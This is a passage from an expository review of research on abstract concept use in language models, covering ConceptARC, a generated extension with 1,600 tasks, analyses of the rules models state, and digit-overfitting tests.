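Researchers have begun to look for concepts in models' internal activity. *Analogical Reasoning Inside Large Language Models* (2025) found that Llama 3.1 70B also did worse as the alphabet moved away from its usual order. The study found no internal representation of "next" that the letter-string problems shared with other tasks, such as naming the next item in a list. This fits the view that the model has several narrow procedures instead of one concept of succession, although the study notes that differences between the tasks might also explain the result.

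Other work suggests that language models use more general mechanisms. *Emergent symbolic mechanisms support abstract reasoning* (2025) describes three stages in how they handle abstract rules. Early parts of the network convert words or letters into variables based on the relations between them, middle parts predict the next variable in the pattern, and late parts retrieve the word or letter that variable stands for.

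*In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* (2026) applied this kind of analysis to letter strings in the ordinary alphabet, using small open models. After two solved examples, the models solved most successor problems but did worse on predecessor problems. Gemma got the changed first letter right in only 23.6% of predecessor problems, although it always copied the unchanged last letter correctly. This failure is easier to interpret than those on shuffled alphabets because the letter order was familiar. Gemma had picked up at least part of the pattern but had trouble producing the earlier letter. Stevenson and colleagues suggest that such difficulties arise because models are trained to predict what follows and so get less practice at going backwards.

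### Newer models and the counting explanation

The tests on altered alphabets described here all used models from 2024 or earlier, and newer models count much better. In *A Dual-Process Perspective on Nudge Susceptibility in LLM-Based GUI Agents* (2026), six models averaged 80.3% on a letter-counting task without step-by-step reasoning and 99.3% with a large amount of it. The two Claude models among them made no mistakes in either condition.

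Counting letters is not quite the same as finding positions in a shuffled alphabet, but testers can use these models to test the counting explanation more precisely. A tester could first confirm that a model measures intervals reliably in the shuffled alphabet, then compare how well it solves analogies there and in the ordinary alphabet. A large remaining gap would be strong evidence against the explanation. If the gap disappeared only when the model reasoned at length, the result would be harder to interpret, because longer reasoning also helps the model find and apply the rule.

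## ConceptARC: sixteen concepts tested in grid puzzles

Letter strings are a natural way to test order and sameness, but grid puzzles can more easily show one thing inside another or a shape with a piece missing. In 2023, Moskvichev and colleagues built ConceptARC, which tests sixteen concepts with puzzles in the ARC format. The solver works out a rule from a few solved examples, then draws the answer for a new grid.

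Each of the sixteen concepts has ten tasks, and each task has three test inputs that follow the same rule, for a total of 160 tasks and 480 test inputs. Mitchell, Palmarini and Moskvichev (2023), in *Comparing Humans, GPT-4, and GPT-4V On Abstraction and Reasoning Tasks*, count each test input as a task, so they give the total as 480 tasks.

Three tasks on sameness show how much the instances differ. In the first, the solver keeps only the objects with the same shape, and in the second, only the lines with the same orientation. In the third, a grey line splits the grid into two smaller grids, and the solver copies both if they are identical but only the left one if they differ.

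A program that matches the outlines of objects might solve the first task, but matching outlines would not help much with the third, where the program has to compare whole patterns and use the result to choose what to draw. The ten tasks in a group therefore test breadth, in the sense used above for text questions. The three test inputs within a task mostly test robustness, because one rule solves them all.

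Moskvichev and colleagues made every task by hand. They doubted that a program could produce interesting and diverse variations on a concept unless it already understood the concept in a general way, and no such program existed.

### People and machines in 2023

The researchers recruited 482 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk and Prolific, two websites where people do small jobs for pay. Most participants worked on 17 tasks in about 45 minutes. Two were for practice, and three were "minimal" tasks, the simplest instances of a concept that the researchers could devise. Participants saw one test input from each task and had three attempts at it. If they solved it, they described their solution in words.

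The researchers then excluded 55 people whose descriptions were empty or meaningless, such as "Nice", and 12 who had failed at least two minimal tasks. That left 415 people, with at least eight for almost every test input. Excluding people like this can make humans look better than they are. But even if all 67 had stayed in and failed every task, the human average would have fallen from 91% to about 78%, still far above the best machine's average of 51%.

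Three machines tried the same test inputs, also with three guesses each. Two were the winning programs from the 2020 ARC competition on Kaggle. The first-place program tries sequences of operations from a hand-written list of 142, such as rotating a grid or extracting an object, until one turns the demonstration inputs into their outputs. The third was GPT-4, which received the grids as rows of digits with almost no instructions. The scores below are percentages of test inputs solved.

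| Concept | People | First-place program | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above and Below | 90 | 70 | 23 |
| Center | 94 | 50 | 33 |
| Clean Up | 97 | 50 | 20 |
| Complete Shape | 85 | 47 | 23 |
| Copy | 94 | 23 | 23 |
| Count | 88 | 60 | 13 |
| Extend To Boundary | 93 | 77 | 7 |
| Extract Objects | 86 | 43 | 3 |
| Filled and Not Filled | 96 | 73 | 17 |
| Horizontal and Vertical | 91 | 43 | 27 |
| Inside and Outside | 91 | 57 | 10 |
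| Move To Boundary | 91 | 37 | 20 |
| Order | 83 | 27 | 27 |
| Same and Different | 88 | 53 | 17 |
| Top and Bottom 2D | 95 | 60 | 23 |
| Top and Bottom 3D | 93 | 50 | 20 |

Averaged over the concepts, people scored 91%, the first-place program 51%, the second-place program 28% and GPT-4 19%. The machine scores are out of date, but they show how an easier benchmark grouped by concept can reveal differences between and within programs. The two programs scored 21% and 19% on the original competition's hidden tasks, but were 23 points apart on ConceptARC, where the first-place program was much better at extending lines than at copying objects.

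The scores for single concepts are imprecise, though. Each machine score comes from 30 test inputs, so at 50% the standard error is about 9 points if the results are independent. The results probably aren't independent, because the three inputs of a task share a rule. If a program always solved all three or none, there would be only ten independent results, and the standard error would be about 16 points. The first-place program's gap of 54 points between Extend To Boundary and Copy is probably real, but a gap of 10 or 20 points between two concepts is little evidence of a real difference.

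GPT-4's scores also depended on the prompt. When Mitchell and colleagues gave it detailed instructions and a solved example, its overall score rose from 19% to 33%, and its score on Top and Bottom 2D rose from 23% to 60%. Some of the original failures therefore happened because the prompt didn't make the task clear. But even with better instructions, GPT-4 solved only 69% of the test inputs in the minimal tasks, while the 482 participants, including those later excluded, solved 95%. GPT-4 therefore had trouble with the simplest instances as well as the variations.

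### Near misses, ambiguous tasks and shortcuts

Because one wrong cell makes an answer incorrect, Moskvichev and colleagues also examined the kinds of mistakes people and programs made. Many human errors were careless, such as making the answer grid one row too large. In other cases, people gave up and submitted a blank grid or a copy of the input.

People also gave answers that were nearly right. In a task on copying, one participant correctly copied a green and red object into a blue rectangle but deleted the original. In a task on extending to a boundary, another drew the line to the right place but turned the object it started from into a solid rectangle. On the same two inputs, the first-place program's answers showed no sign of copying or extending anything. The researchers judged these errors by eye and may have read the human ones generously, but these two are hard to explain unless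 the participants had understood most of each rule.

Extra attempts let people correct such slips. In *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025) found in unpublished data from the 2023 study that people got 73% right on their first attempt. The human score of 91% is therefore not comparable to a model's score from a single attempt.

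The size of the answer matters too. On first attempts, people got 61% on Count and 89% on Clean Up, their best concept. OpenAI's o3, a model that reasons at length before it answers, got 80% on Count but 47% on Clean Up when it received the grids as text and could run code. Many Count answers are a single short row or column, while Clean Up requires the solver to remove stray cells and reproduce the rest of the grid. Beger and colleagues suggest that models struggle to produce complex grids. If so, the Clean Up score measures the ability to draw the answer as much as the ability to recognise what is out of place.

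Moskvichev and colleagues also concede that in a small number of tasks, a test input has more than one reasonable answer, which can lower anyone's score. A solver can pass a few tasks by returning the input unchanged, which slightly inflates the machine scores because the Kaggle programs tend to do that by default.

Wrong rules that fit the demonstrations but fail on the test inputs are more common, at least for some solvers. *Vector Symbolic Algebras for the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus* (Joffe and Eliasmith, 2025) describes a program that infers how objects change and turns this into general rules. Its rules gave the correct output for 79.1% of ConceptARC's demonstrations but only 20.5% of its test inputs. For the concept Extend To Boundary, the figures were 93% and 3%.

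Success on a whole concept group is little evidence of understanding if the developers fitted their program to that group. Favole, Squillero and colleagues (2026), in *Ceci n'est pas une pipe*, built a program that searches for combinations of hand-written operations. They used ConceptARC to find which operations it lacked, then added them. With two attempts per test input, its overall score rose from 36.9% to 99.4%, and its score on Count rose from 7% to 100%. They call the near-perfect overall score unsurprising.

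With the additions, the program solved 110 of the 400 public evaluation tasks in the original ARC, up from 73. On the harder ARC-AGI-2, it solved three of the 120 public evaluation tasks both before and after. Moskvichev and colleagues claim that shortcuts are very unlikely to solve most of a concept group. This seems right for a program whose developers have not seen the group, but it is less convincing once they have used the group as a list of things to fix.

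### A generator for new tasks

The same worry applies to language models, which may have trained on ConceptARC because it has been public since 2023. *ConceptARC at Scale* (November 2026) describes a program that generates new tasks for the sixteen concepts. The researchers used it to make ConceptARC-100, a set of 1,600 tasks, each with three demonstrations and ten test inputs.

The generator builds a task from three parts. The layout says what the input grid contains, the selector says which objects or regions the rule applies to, and the action says what happens to them. One "Inside and Outside" task has these parts:

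- **Layout:** a hollow yellow rectangle among red markers, each one cell in size.
- **Selector:** the objects inside the rectangle.
- **Action:** recolour them green.

To make an example, the generator draws a random scene within the limits of the layout, then turns the markers inside the rectangle green to produce the output grid. It throws out scenes that do not suit the rule and repeats the process until it has enough different examples. For many tasks, it also varies properties that matter across the demonstrations, such as the number of objects. If the rectangle always held exactly two markers, a solver could not tell whether the number was part of the rule.

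The concept limits which parts can go together. For "Inside and Outside", the selector has to depend on what contains what, but the action can vary much more, so other tasks in the group remove the selected objects or make them grow. A task whose selector picks objects above a reference object belongs to "Above and Below" instead. Eight of the sixteen concepts mainly limit the selector in this way, while the other eight, such as "Count" and "Extend To Boundary", mainly limit the action. The parts must also be compatible, so a selector based on what is inside a container needs a layout that has one.

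This partly answers the doubt that Moskvichev and colleagues expressed in 2023. The generator can express all the original hand-made tasks, and its programs reproduce their answers. It also produces far more new tasks than anyone would want to draw by hand. But people wrote its parts (20 families of layouts, 15 of selectors and 28 of actions) and decided which combinations count as instances of a concept. People still had to supply the understanding that the 2023 researchers thought necessary when they wrote the code for "inside". The generator cannot produce an instance that needs a part nobody has written.

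### Checking the tasks

A research assistant reviewed all 1,600 tasks and found faults in 6.2%. Either the rule changed between examples or the demonstrations were not enough to determine the rule. The researchers corrected these tasks and had the whole set reviewed again. The second review found four more faulty tasks, which they also corrected.

The assistant also guessed which concept each task was meant to test, choosing from the sixteen names or "other", and got 96.75% right. This is a good result because the concepts overlap. For example, a task about counting the objects in a box involves Inside and Outside as well as Count. Complete Shape was the least recognisable concept, and the assistant chose "other" for 8% of its tasks.

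To find duplicates, the researchers took pairs of tasks from different concepts and ran each task's program on the other's input grids. If both programs gave the right answer on every grid, the tasks shared a rule in practice, even if their grids looked nothing alike. The researchers found five such pairs and replaced them.

These checks show that the tasks are consistent and that a person who sees the answers can recognise the concept. The study did not test people on the tasks, so the checks do not show how hard they are to solve. As with the handmade matrices about sameness and progression, we have no human score to compare with a drop in the models' scores.

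### Results on the new tasks

The researchers tested eight open-weight language models, which anyone can download and run, and two small networks that they trained on the tasks. They left out proprietary models so that others could reproduce the results. The scores therefore don't show what the strongest models of late 2026 can do.

All eight language models reasoned before answering and had one attempt at each test input. Qwen3.5-27B scored highest, at 63.5%, followed by Gemma-4-31B at 58.0% and GPT-OSS-120B at 45.4%. Model generation mattered more than size. Qwen3-32B, an older and slightly larger Qwen model, scored only 10.5%.

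The researchers also ran the models on the original ConceptARC. The following percentages cover nine of the sixteen concepts and the overall average.

| Concept | Qwen3.5-27B, original | Qwen3.5-27B, new | Gemma-4-31B, original | Gemma-4-31B, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Center | 98 | 83 | 96 | 80 |
| Extend To Boundary | 94 | 81 | 93 | 77 |
| Above and Below | 93 | 73 | 91 | 75 |
| Top and Bottom 2D | 94 | 66 | 91 | 74 |
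| Clean Up | 74 | 59 | 64 | 50 |
| Inside and Outside | 80 | 58 | 84 | 61 |
| Order | 73 | 40 | 57 | 28 |
| Same and Different | 96 | 36 | 84 | 44 |
| Count | 91 | 33 | 92 | 28 |
| All sixteen | 87 | 63 | 79 | 58 |

On the original tasks, Qwen3.5-27B did better with one attempt than people did on their first, although people saw coloured pictures and the model received digits. Three years earlier, GPT-4 had scored 19% with three guesses.

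Qwen3.5-27B scored 23 points lower overall on the new tasks than on the original ones. It may have seen the original tasks in training. The researchers suspect that some models may have, partly because they judge the new tasks to be no harder. Alternatively, the new tasks may be harder, at least for models.

The losses are too uneven for memory alone to explain them. Qwen3.5-27B lost about 15 points on Center and nearly 60 each on Count and on Same and Different. For Count, the researchers point to a change of format. In the original tasks the solver usually draws the total as a separate bar, whereas in the new ones it draws coloured bars or stripes over the input grid. A model that gets 91% with one format and 33% with the other may still be able to count but have trouble working out where the stripes go or reproducing a larger grid correctly.

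VARC, one of the small networks, is a vision transformer with about 18 million parameters, trained from scratch without the original ConceptARC. It scored 39% on Inside and Outside, 5% on Count and 0.1% on Order. Since VARC could not have memorized the original puzzles, its low scores on Count and Order also suggest that these groups are hard in their own right.

A cleaner test would use the generator, which can express the original tasks as programs, to make new demonstrations and test inputs for the old rules. If models did much worse on the new grids, they had probably remembered the old ones. If they did about as well, the lower scores on ConceptARC-100 would mostly reflect harder rules or more awkward formats. Human scores on the new tasks would also help distinguish between these explanations.

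### Solving one test input and solving all ten

Each task had ten test inputs, so the researchers could also check whether a model that solved one would solve the rest. Qwen3.5-27B solved at least one input in 93% of the tasks and all ten in only 23%. Some gap is inevitable because a solver that knows the rule will still make occasional mistakes, but the researchers conclude that the models often fail to apply a rule consistently.

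Faulty test inputs could have caused some of the failures, but in at least 69% of the tasks each test input was solved by at least one model, so those inputs were evidently solvable. The limit on output length is another possible cause, since the researchers counted any answer that exceeded it as wrong. A model may also have found a rule that is nearly right. In the task with the yellow rectangle, for example, a model that recolours every marker near the middle of the grid would succeed whenever the rectangle was there. With a single test input, the tester might well have credited that model with the concept of being inside.

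The researchers tested the idea of nearly-right rules on VARC, which learns differently from a language model. It trains on the demonstrations of all 1,600 tasks together and learns a separate embedding for each task, a list of numbers that should come to encode the rule. To solve a test input, it combines the grid with that task's embedding. Trained on three demonstrations per task, VARC solved 17.6% of the test inputs and got all ten test inputs right in 2% of the tasks.

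They then used the generator to make 24 demonstrations per task and trained VARC again. On the same test inputs it scored 77.4%, and it got all ten right in 58.3% of the tasks, which is better than any of the language models. VARC could therefore represent most of the rules, but three examples had been too few to distinguish the right rule from the others that fitted.

This does not show that VARC understands concepts better than Qwen3.5-27B. VARC trained on 38,400 solved examples of these same tasks, while Qwen3.5-27B had three demonstrations in its prompt and no training on the set. VARC also cannot attempt a new task until someone trains an embedding for it. We also don't know whether the language models make errors because they have too few examples. A tester could find out by putting 24 demonstrations in their prompts as well.

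### How the models group tasks internally

A model might solve two "Inside and Outside" tasks but represent them as unrelated puzzles, and scores alone cannot show whether it does. The researchers therefore looked at the models' internal activity, which at any point in the text is a long list of numbers for each layer of the network. They recorded it at the end of the third demonstration, when the model has been given everything it needs to infer the rule. For each task, they averaged the activity over eight different sets of demonstrations to reduce the influence of particular grids' details.

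They then measured how well various labels explained which tasks the model represented as similar. Take a task i, another task j with the same label and a third task k with a different one. The score for the label is

P(d(hᵢ, hⱼ) < d(hᵢ, hₖ)),

where h is a task's averaged activity and d is the cosine distance, which is small when two lists of numbers point in nearly the same direction. This is the probability that the task with the shared label is the closer one. Like the AUC used for same-different networks, it is 50% if the label makes no difference and 100% if the label separates the tasks perfectly.

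In the early layers of Qwen3.5-27B, the representations of tasks with similar layouts were closest together. In later layers, the action mattered more, and its score peaked at layer 39. VARC has no comparable point in a text, so the researchers used its task embeddings instead.

| Label | Qwen3.5-27B, layer 39 | VARC embeddings |
|---|---|---|
| Action | 73.4% | 86.2% |
| Concept | 64.5% | 70.8% |
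| Layout | 62.5% | 57.1% |
| Selector | 57.7% | 54.8% |

Both systems grouped tasks by what the solver has to do, such as recolour or move something, more than by the concept the task was meant to test. For concepts like Count or Copy, the concept and the action are nearly the same. But Qwen3.5-27B's score for actions was even higher, about 76%, among concepts like Inside and Outside, which do not require a particular action.

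Tasks that share an action might still have been grouped together only because they look alike. Recolouring, for instance, changes fewer cells than cropping does. To control for this, the researchers described each example by 30 visual features, including grid size, the share of each colour and the number of cells that changed. They then compared only tasks j and k that had the same kind of layout and were among the closest quarter of pairs in appearance. The peak score for Qwen3.5-27B fell only from 73.4% to 71.6%. The control made much more difference in the early and late layers, so the grouping in those layers depended more on appearance.

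As a further check, they calculated the same score from a larger set of visual features, without using the model, and got 60.0%. The features they measured therefore account for only part of the grouping in the middle layers, though tasks with the same action might also share an unmeasured visual property.

These results do not show that the models lack the sixteen concepts. The concept label scored well above 50% in both systems. In a map of VARC's embeddings, tasks that make objects grow formed one cluster, and within it the tasks about objects inside a container lay apart from those about objects outside it. A person who understood "inside" might also sort the puzzles by the action each one required. The timing of the researchers' measurement may also have favoured actions, since the model had just finished an output grid and could compare it with the input.

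*ConceptARC at Scale* acknowledges that its whole analysis is correlational. It shows that information about the action is present in the model's activity, but the model may not use that information to produce its answer. The researchers suggest testing this by changing the activity for one task so that it resembles another cluster, then seeing what the model draws. If Qwen3.5-27B moved the red markers instead of turning them green, that would be good evidence that the grouping affects how it solves the task.

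## The rules behind right answers on ConceptARC

Several language models now match or beat people's first-attempt accuracy on ConceptARC when given the grids as text. But a model can produce the right grid using an unintended rule, so Beger and colleagues asked three models to state a rule along with each grid, then judged whether the rule used the intended concept.

### ARC scores in late 2026

Accuracy is also becoming less informative on the harder ARC tests, because the best systems are approaching the maximum score. ARC Prize (2025), the foundation that runs the ARC contests, reported that the winner that year scored 24% on the hidden ARC-AGI-2 tasks. In the 2026 contest, Yi-Chia Chen's program scored 91.25% and three other teams passed 85%, according to Faisal's *ARC Prize 2026* (2026).

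ARC-AGI-3, launched in March 2026, replaces the puzzles with turn-based games that come without instructions, so the player must discover the goal by trial and error. Scores depend heavily on the harness, the software that connects the model to the game. The standard harness lets a model carry forward notes it selects. A "provider adapter" also preserves the model's reasoning between moves. The table shows the best scores in per cent. The first row is from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, and the rest are from Faisal.

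| Model | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7 | 99.9 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3 | 100 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8 | 97.5 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2 | not given |

Astra scored 99.9% with a harness whose adapter mainly lets the model reuse its own earlier work, so the lower score without the adapter probably reflects lost memory more than an inability to work out the games. The headline of Constantin's *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* (2026) nevertheless credits the harness for the 99.9%. Neither score shows which concepts the model used.

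### Sorting the rules

Beger and colleagues tested OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 on all 480 ConceptARC test inputs, with one attempt at each. For comparison, they used the rules that people had written in Moskvichev and colleagues' study. They sorted the rules into three classes:

- **Correct-intended:** the rule fits the demonstrations and uses the intended concept.
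- **Correct-unintended:** the rule fits the demonstrations without capturing the intended concept.
- **Incorrect:** the rule does not fit all the demonstrations.

In one task, the solver has to remove the top and bottom objects and leave the others. One person wrote exactly that, and Claude's rule was to remove the topmost and bottommost coloured regions. Both rules are correct-intended.

Gemini's rule was to sort the shapes from smallest to largest, break ties by colour code, and remove the first two. The colour codes are the digits that stand for colours in the text version, and their order is not meant to matter. The rule still fitted every demonstration, so the researchers classed it as correct-unintended. o3's rule was to remove every object of the smallest size. It did not fit all the demonstrations, so it was incorrect.

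Some invented grids show how the three rules can agree at first and then come apart. The numbers in brackets are the colour codes.

| Grid | Objects from top to bottom | Intended rule removes | Gemini's rule removes | o3's rule removes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First demonstration | blue (1), 4 cells; grey (5), 6 cells; red (2), 4 cells | blue, red | blue, red | blue, red |
| Second demonstration | red (2), cyan (8), green (3), 4 cells each | red, green | red, green | all three |
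| Test input | green (3), blue (1), magenta (6), 4 cells each | green, magenta | blue, green | all three |

On the real test input, Gemini's rule produced the wrong grid. An unintended rule can also succeed. Another task was to return the colour in the middle of the grid, and Claude's rule was to find the codes that appeared least often and return the second smallest. That rule fitted the demonstrations and happened to give the right answer, so a tester who looked only at accuracy would have counted it as evidence that Claude had the concept of a middle.

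### Checking the labels

Sorting rules takes judgement, so four raters independently classified the same 192 rules, taken from 48 test inputs. Any two raters agreed on 84.8% of the rules on average. They would have agreed on some of them by luck, and Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ)/(1 − pₑ),

where pₒ is the observed agreement and pₑ is the agreement we would expect if the raters handed out labels at random in their usual proportions. The average kappa was 0.70, which implies that luck alone would produce agreement of about 49%. For the main results, one researcher labelled each rule, a second reviewed the label, and the team discussed any disagreement.

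Random labelling mistakes would probably affect people's and models' rules about equally, so they are unlikely to create a large difference between the two. A bias for or against models could, and raters could often guess where a rule came from because models write about cells and rows more often than people do.

A model might also state one rule and use another. Beger and colleagues checked whether each stated rule matched the grid that came with it, even when the grid was wrong. For text, the two matched in 98.1% of o3's answers, 94.5% of Gemini's and 92.4% of Claude's, excluding answers with an unclear rule or an unusable grid.

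This is good evidence about the wrong grids. If Gemini states an odd rule and then makes the mistake that rule predicts, it probably followed the rule. The check is much weaker for right grids, because the intended rule and an unintended one both produce the same grid. Claude could conceivably have found the colour in the middle and then written a strange explanation.

### Right grids and intended rules

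On text versions of the tasks, o3 scored 77.1% at medium reasoning effort, and 75.6% at the same effort when it could also run Python code. People scored 73% on their first attempt. But o3 gave an unintended or incorrect rule for about 27% of its right answers with Python, compared with about 7% for people.

The table gives percentages for all three models at medium effort with Python. The figures for intended rules follow from the study's breakdown of right and wrong grids. They include every intended rule, whether or not the grid was right.

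| Solver | Right grid | Intended rule | Share of right grids with an unintended or incorrect rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3, text | 75.6 | 57.3 | 27.3 |
| Gemini, text | 60.4 | 46.0 | 27.6 |
| Claude, text | 55.0 | 57.5 | 18.6 |
| o3, pictures | 29.2 | 40.0 | 30.0 |
| Gemini, pictures | 5.8 | 23.5 | 21.4 |
| Claude, pictures | 6.9 | 14.4 | 39.4 |
| People, pictures | 73.0 | at least 54.0 | 7.3 |

In text, Claude found the intended rule as often as o3 did, although its accuracy was 20 points lower. Some of its answers were marked wrong only because of their format. When the researchers accepted correct grids in other formats, Claude's score rose from 55.0% to 59.2% with Python, and from 60.2% to 72.5% without it. These rules give little support for concluding from the accuracy gap that o3 had the better grasp of the concepts.

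In the same breakdown, intended rules led to right answers much more often than unintended ones. In text, o3 stated an intended rule for 275 test inputs and got 264 of them right (96%). It stated an unintended rule that fitted the demonstrations for 137 inputs and got 76 right (55%). Gemini's figures were almost the same, at 95% and 54%.

This eases the worry that strange explanations misdescribe the rules the models used. If the models had usually applied the intended rule and described it badly, their grids should have been right nearly as often when they stated an unintended rule as when they stated an intended one. They may still have misdescribed the intended rule for some of the 76 right answers, but they must have used many of the unintended rules they stated.

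On average, unintended rules made up about 30% of the rules that fitted the demonstrations in text, but the share was 71% for Top and Bottom 3D, where shapes overlap as if stacked, and 52% for Clean Up. In one stacking task, Claude identified the bottom shape as the one whose colour filled the smallest share of the box around it. A covered shape tends to have fewer visible cells, and the rule would have worked on all three test inputs. It would fail if the top shape were thin and sparse.

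### Intended rules with wrong grids

The models' accuracy fell sharply when the tasks were shown as pictures. o3 got 5.6% of the grids right at medium effort, and 29.2% when it could run Python and use image-analysis software. With these tools, it gave the intended rule for 40.0% of the inputs. Gemini and Claude also found the intended rule more often than they produced the right grid.

o3 therefore recognised many rules that it could not carry out. With pictures, it got the right grid for only 51% of the inputs on which it stated the intended rule, compared with 96% in text. Beger and colleagues judged that perceptual mistakes had contributed to 49% of o3's picture answers and 77% of Gemini's. The models misjudged the size of the grid, put objects slightly out of place or matched colours to the wrong codes.

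Accuracy can therefore mislead in both directions. It overstated o3's ability to use the concepts in text and understated it with pictures. o3 still found the intended rule less often with pictures, so it may not have understood the puzzles equally well in both forms. Poor perception may explain some of that difference too, because a solver that misreads the demonstrations is unlikely to find the rule that connects them.

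### Replacing the digits with symbols

So many rules relied on colour codes that Beger and colleagues ran a small extra test. They replaced each digit in the grids with a symbol, such as an exclamation mark for 0 and a question mark for 1, changing nothing else. They ran the digit and symbol versions twice each on OpenAI's GPT-5.2, a newer model than o3. The test used the public evaluation tasks of the original ARC, now called ARC-AGI-1, and of ARC-AGI-2. The table shows accuracy in per cent.

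| Tasks | Digits, two runs | Symbols, two runs |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | 77.2 and 80.8 | 63.2 and 67.1 |
| ARC-AGI-2 | 22.5 and 23.5 | 16.8 and 13.5 |

The drop on ARC-AGI-1 is about 14 points, far more than the difference between two runs of the same version. Beger and colleagues conclude that models such as GPT-5.2 have overfitted to the digits through training on ARC tasks. ARC Prize had found a hint of the same overfitting in Gemini 3 Deep Think, which referred to 3 as green and 6 as magenta while solving a puzzle. Those are the standard ARC colours, but the prompt had mentioned neither ARC nor what the digits stood for.

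Familiarity with the digits could help a model in several ways. It might use shortcuts based on their order, as Gemini did with the top and bottom objects. It might remember particular tasks, since these evaluation sets are public. Or it might read rows of digits better than rows of punctuation, which would make the symbol version harder even for a model that used no shortcuts.

A tester could separate the last explanation from the other two by keeping the digits but shuffling which colour each one stands for. If GPT-5.2 did as well as before, the punctuation was probably the problem. If it lost another 14 points, it had been relying on the usual codes or on memory of the tasks.

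### Comparing the models with people

The 7% figure for people is uncertain because the researchers could not classify about 19% of the rules behind people's right answers. These rules were missing, unclear or beside the point, and none are counted as unintended in the 7%. Excluding them from the total raises the figure to 9%. If all of these answers relied on unintended or incorrect rules, the figure would be 26%, almost the same as o3's 27%.

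That extreme is very unlikely, because people paid to solve puzzles have little reason to describe them carefully, and a vague description isn't a sign of a shortcut. The true figure is probably much nearer 9% than 26%, but the study cannot rule out a gap considerably smaller than 20 points. Beger and colleagues acknowledge the problem and call for better data from people in future studies. Since people described only the tasks they had solved, we also don't know how often they found the intended rule but drew the wrong grid.

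People also saw coloured pictures, while the models in the main comparison received digits. A person solving the puzzles from rows of digits might well start noticing which digit was largest. Beger and colleagues reply that nobody has tested this, and that it would not affect their main point. They argue that the models' rules show it is unsafe to take high scores on these same digits as a sign of humanlike abstraction, as others had done.

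The reply works for that inference, but it does not justify the further claim that models are less inclined than people to use the intended concepts, because the two groups solved different versions of the puzzles. This difference may also affect the wording of the rules. Models mentioned cells, rows and numbers more often than people did, and objects and shapes less often, but a solver given rows of numbers will naturally write about them.

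The picture results suggest that digits were not the whole cause, since 30% of o3's right answers with pictures still had an unintended or incorrect rule. This is only partial evidence, because o3 may have used Python to turn the pictures back into numbers, and a misread picture can lead to a rule that looks like a shortcut.

The models did not always give the same kind of rule for the same puzzle. The researchers ran each model three times on 48 of the test inputs, using text without Python. Each model's overall percentages stayed stable, but its rules fell into the same class all three times for only 54% to 56% of the inputs. Two runs of the same model agreed on the class 66% to 71% of the time. Two raters classifying the same rule agreed 85% of the time, so inconsistent rating probably explains only part of the variation.

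Beger and colleagues therefore present their results as general patterns rather than fixed strategies for particular tasks. If o3 produces the intended rule on one run and an unintended one on the next, it can find the concept but does not reliably select it. This is a milder fault than lacking the concept, but it matters just as much to someone who gets only one answer.

All three models date from 2025, and the researchers have not classified rules from newer ones. The later gains in accuracy could have come from better use of the intended concepts, better shortcuts, or both.

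### Human concepts as the standard

Even if o3 does use unintended rules more often than people, it isn't obvious that this should count against it. Beger and colleagues say that a correct-unintended rule is not a mistake, since it fits all the evidence the solver was given.

Millière and Rathkopf make the objection more general. They use the term "mechanistic chauvinism" for the habit of dismissing a model's strategy as not real competence just because it differs from the human one. They judge a procedure by whether it works in general, as with their network that adds in its own way. If they are right, a tester who marks a model's rules against a human concept is measuring the model's similarity to people rather than its understanding.

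The unintended rules in the study vary widely in how general they are. For an Inside and Outside task, Gemini's rule turned a magenta cell black if it touched a black area that reached the edge of the grid. This is close to a proper definition of "outside", because an area is outside a closed shape if a path leads from it to the edge without crossing the shape. But the rule applies to cells instead of objects, so it would leave the middle cell of a solid 3-by-3 magenta block unchanged.

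Claude's rule for stacked shapes is worse because it relies on a side effect of one shape covering another, and it works only when the shapes are about equally solid. Gemini's rule about colour codes is worse still because it is unrelated to position. Putting all three rules in one class hides these differences, which matter for judging how far a model's ability extends.

Beger and colleagues give two answers to the general objection. The first is that ARC was meant to test reasoning with humanlike concepts, and enthusiasts have read high scores as signs of such reasoning. Human concepts are therefore the right standard for judging whether they are right. This is convincing, but it leaves open whether a model that fails the standard has some other general ability.

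Their second, practical answer is that models need to grasp human abstractions to generalise and to explain themselves to people, though they accept that unfamiliar reasoning can be welcome, for example in finding patterns in proteins. This is persuasive about explanation but less so about generalising, since a concept can be general without being human. ARC Prize found that GPT-6 Astra worked out ARC-AGI-3 games by writing their mechanics as logical rules in a shorthand of its own, and that it used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of the levels. The shorthand may stand for quite ordinary concepts, but the model coped with unfamiliar games despite using such a strange notation.

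A better reason to care about human concepts in these puzzles is that when several rules fit the demonstrations, the answer key follows the one the designers had in mind. At least one person stated the intended rule for 476 of the 480 test inputs, so the designers' choices were not eccentric. A model that shares people's concepts has a good chance of guessing the intended rule. An assistant has to make the same kind of guess when someone shows it three corrected invoices and asks for the same correction on a fourth, because a different rule that also fits the three may be no use to that person.

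Testers could measure generality separately by turning each stated rule into a program and running it on new grids. The task generator from *ConceptARC at Scale* could supply the grids, if testers varied the features that might make the rules give different answers, such as the thickness of objects or the order of colour codes. If a rule's output kept matching the answer key, there would be little reason to mark the model down for the rule's unfamiliar wording. A rule that matched only when the shapes were thin or the codes were in order would be a shortcut.

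## Defining a concept and using it: the Potemkin study

Language models given ConceptARC puzzles as text nearly always drew grids that matched the rules they stated. But slightly older models often defined a named concept, such as the haiku, correctly and then failed to follow the definition. In *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025) named this failure after Potemkin villages, which are façades with nothing behind them.

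In one of their examples, GPT-4o correctly explained that in an ABAB poem the first line rhymes with the third and the second with the fourth. It then had to complete the third line of a poem whose other lines ended in "out", "frost" and "lost". It chose "soft", and when asked, it seemed to recognise that "soft" does not rhyme with "out". The researchers argue that no person would give this combination of answers. That claim may be too strong, since "soft" nearly rhymes with "frost" and "lost", and a careless person could match the wrong lines and notice the mistake on rereading.

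### Why a few questions suffice for people

Teachers can't check how a student would classify every possible poem, so they ask a few questions and infer from the answers whether the student understands the concept. Mancoridis and colleagues explain what makes this inference valid.

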